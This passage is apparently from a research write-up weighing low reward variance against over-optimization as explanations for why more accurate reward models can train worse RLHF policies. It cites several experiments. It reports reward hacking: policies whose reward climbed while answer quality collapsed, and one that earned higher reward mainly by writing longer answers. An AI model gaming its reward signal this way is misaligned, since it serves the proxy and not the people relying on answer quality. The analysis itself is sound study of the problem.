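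Chen, Zhu and colleagues reported in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) that moderately accurate reward models trained better language models than highly accurate ones did. They used small reward models to judge the relevance, factuality and completeness of answers to questions. Reward variance or helpful mistakes could explain the result, but so could over-optimization if the more accurate reward models had larger errors among the best answers.

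### Which explanation fits which result

The reward model's scores during training can help distinguish between low reward variance and over-optimization as explanations. The scores rise slowly when reward variance is low, but under over-optimization they rise steadily while the quality of the answers stalls or falls.

The policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed while its reward rose steadily, which fits over-optimization. So does the result from NVIDIA's team, whose policy earned higher rewards from the team's 7-billion-parameter reward model mainly by writing longer answers. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* describes reward models that did well in best-of-N sampling but soon made the policy worse in PPO, which also fits over-optimization.

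Reward variance, which Malik and colleagues mention, could explain why the three Llama-based reward models in the RewardBench 2 experiments were excellent at best-of-16 but trained poor policies. Weakening the KL penalty has the same effect on the ideal policy as widening all the gaps between scores, but it didn't help these reward models catch up, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation. Slow learning could still be the cause, and measuring the variance of their scores on the Tülu policy's answers would test this directly.

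Reward variance can't explain the results of Frick and colleagues' experiment with Chatbot Arena votes. They trained the policies with DPO and used the reward models only to rank answers, so J and K, which rank answers identically, would have produced the same training data. Errors in ranking the best answers are a more plausible explanation, since the preferred answer in each training pair was the one the reward model ranked highest out of 16. But PPE's measure of a reward model's top-ranked answer predicted the votes less well than plain accuracy did.
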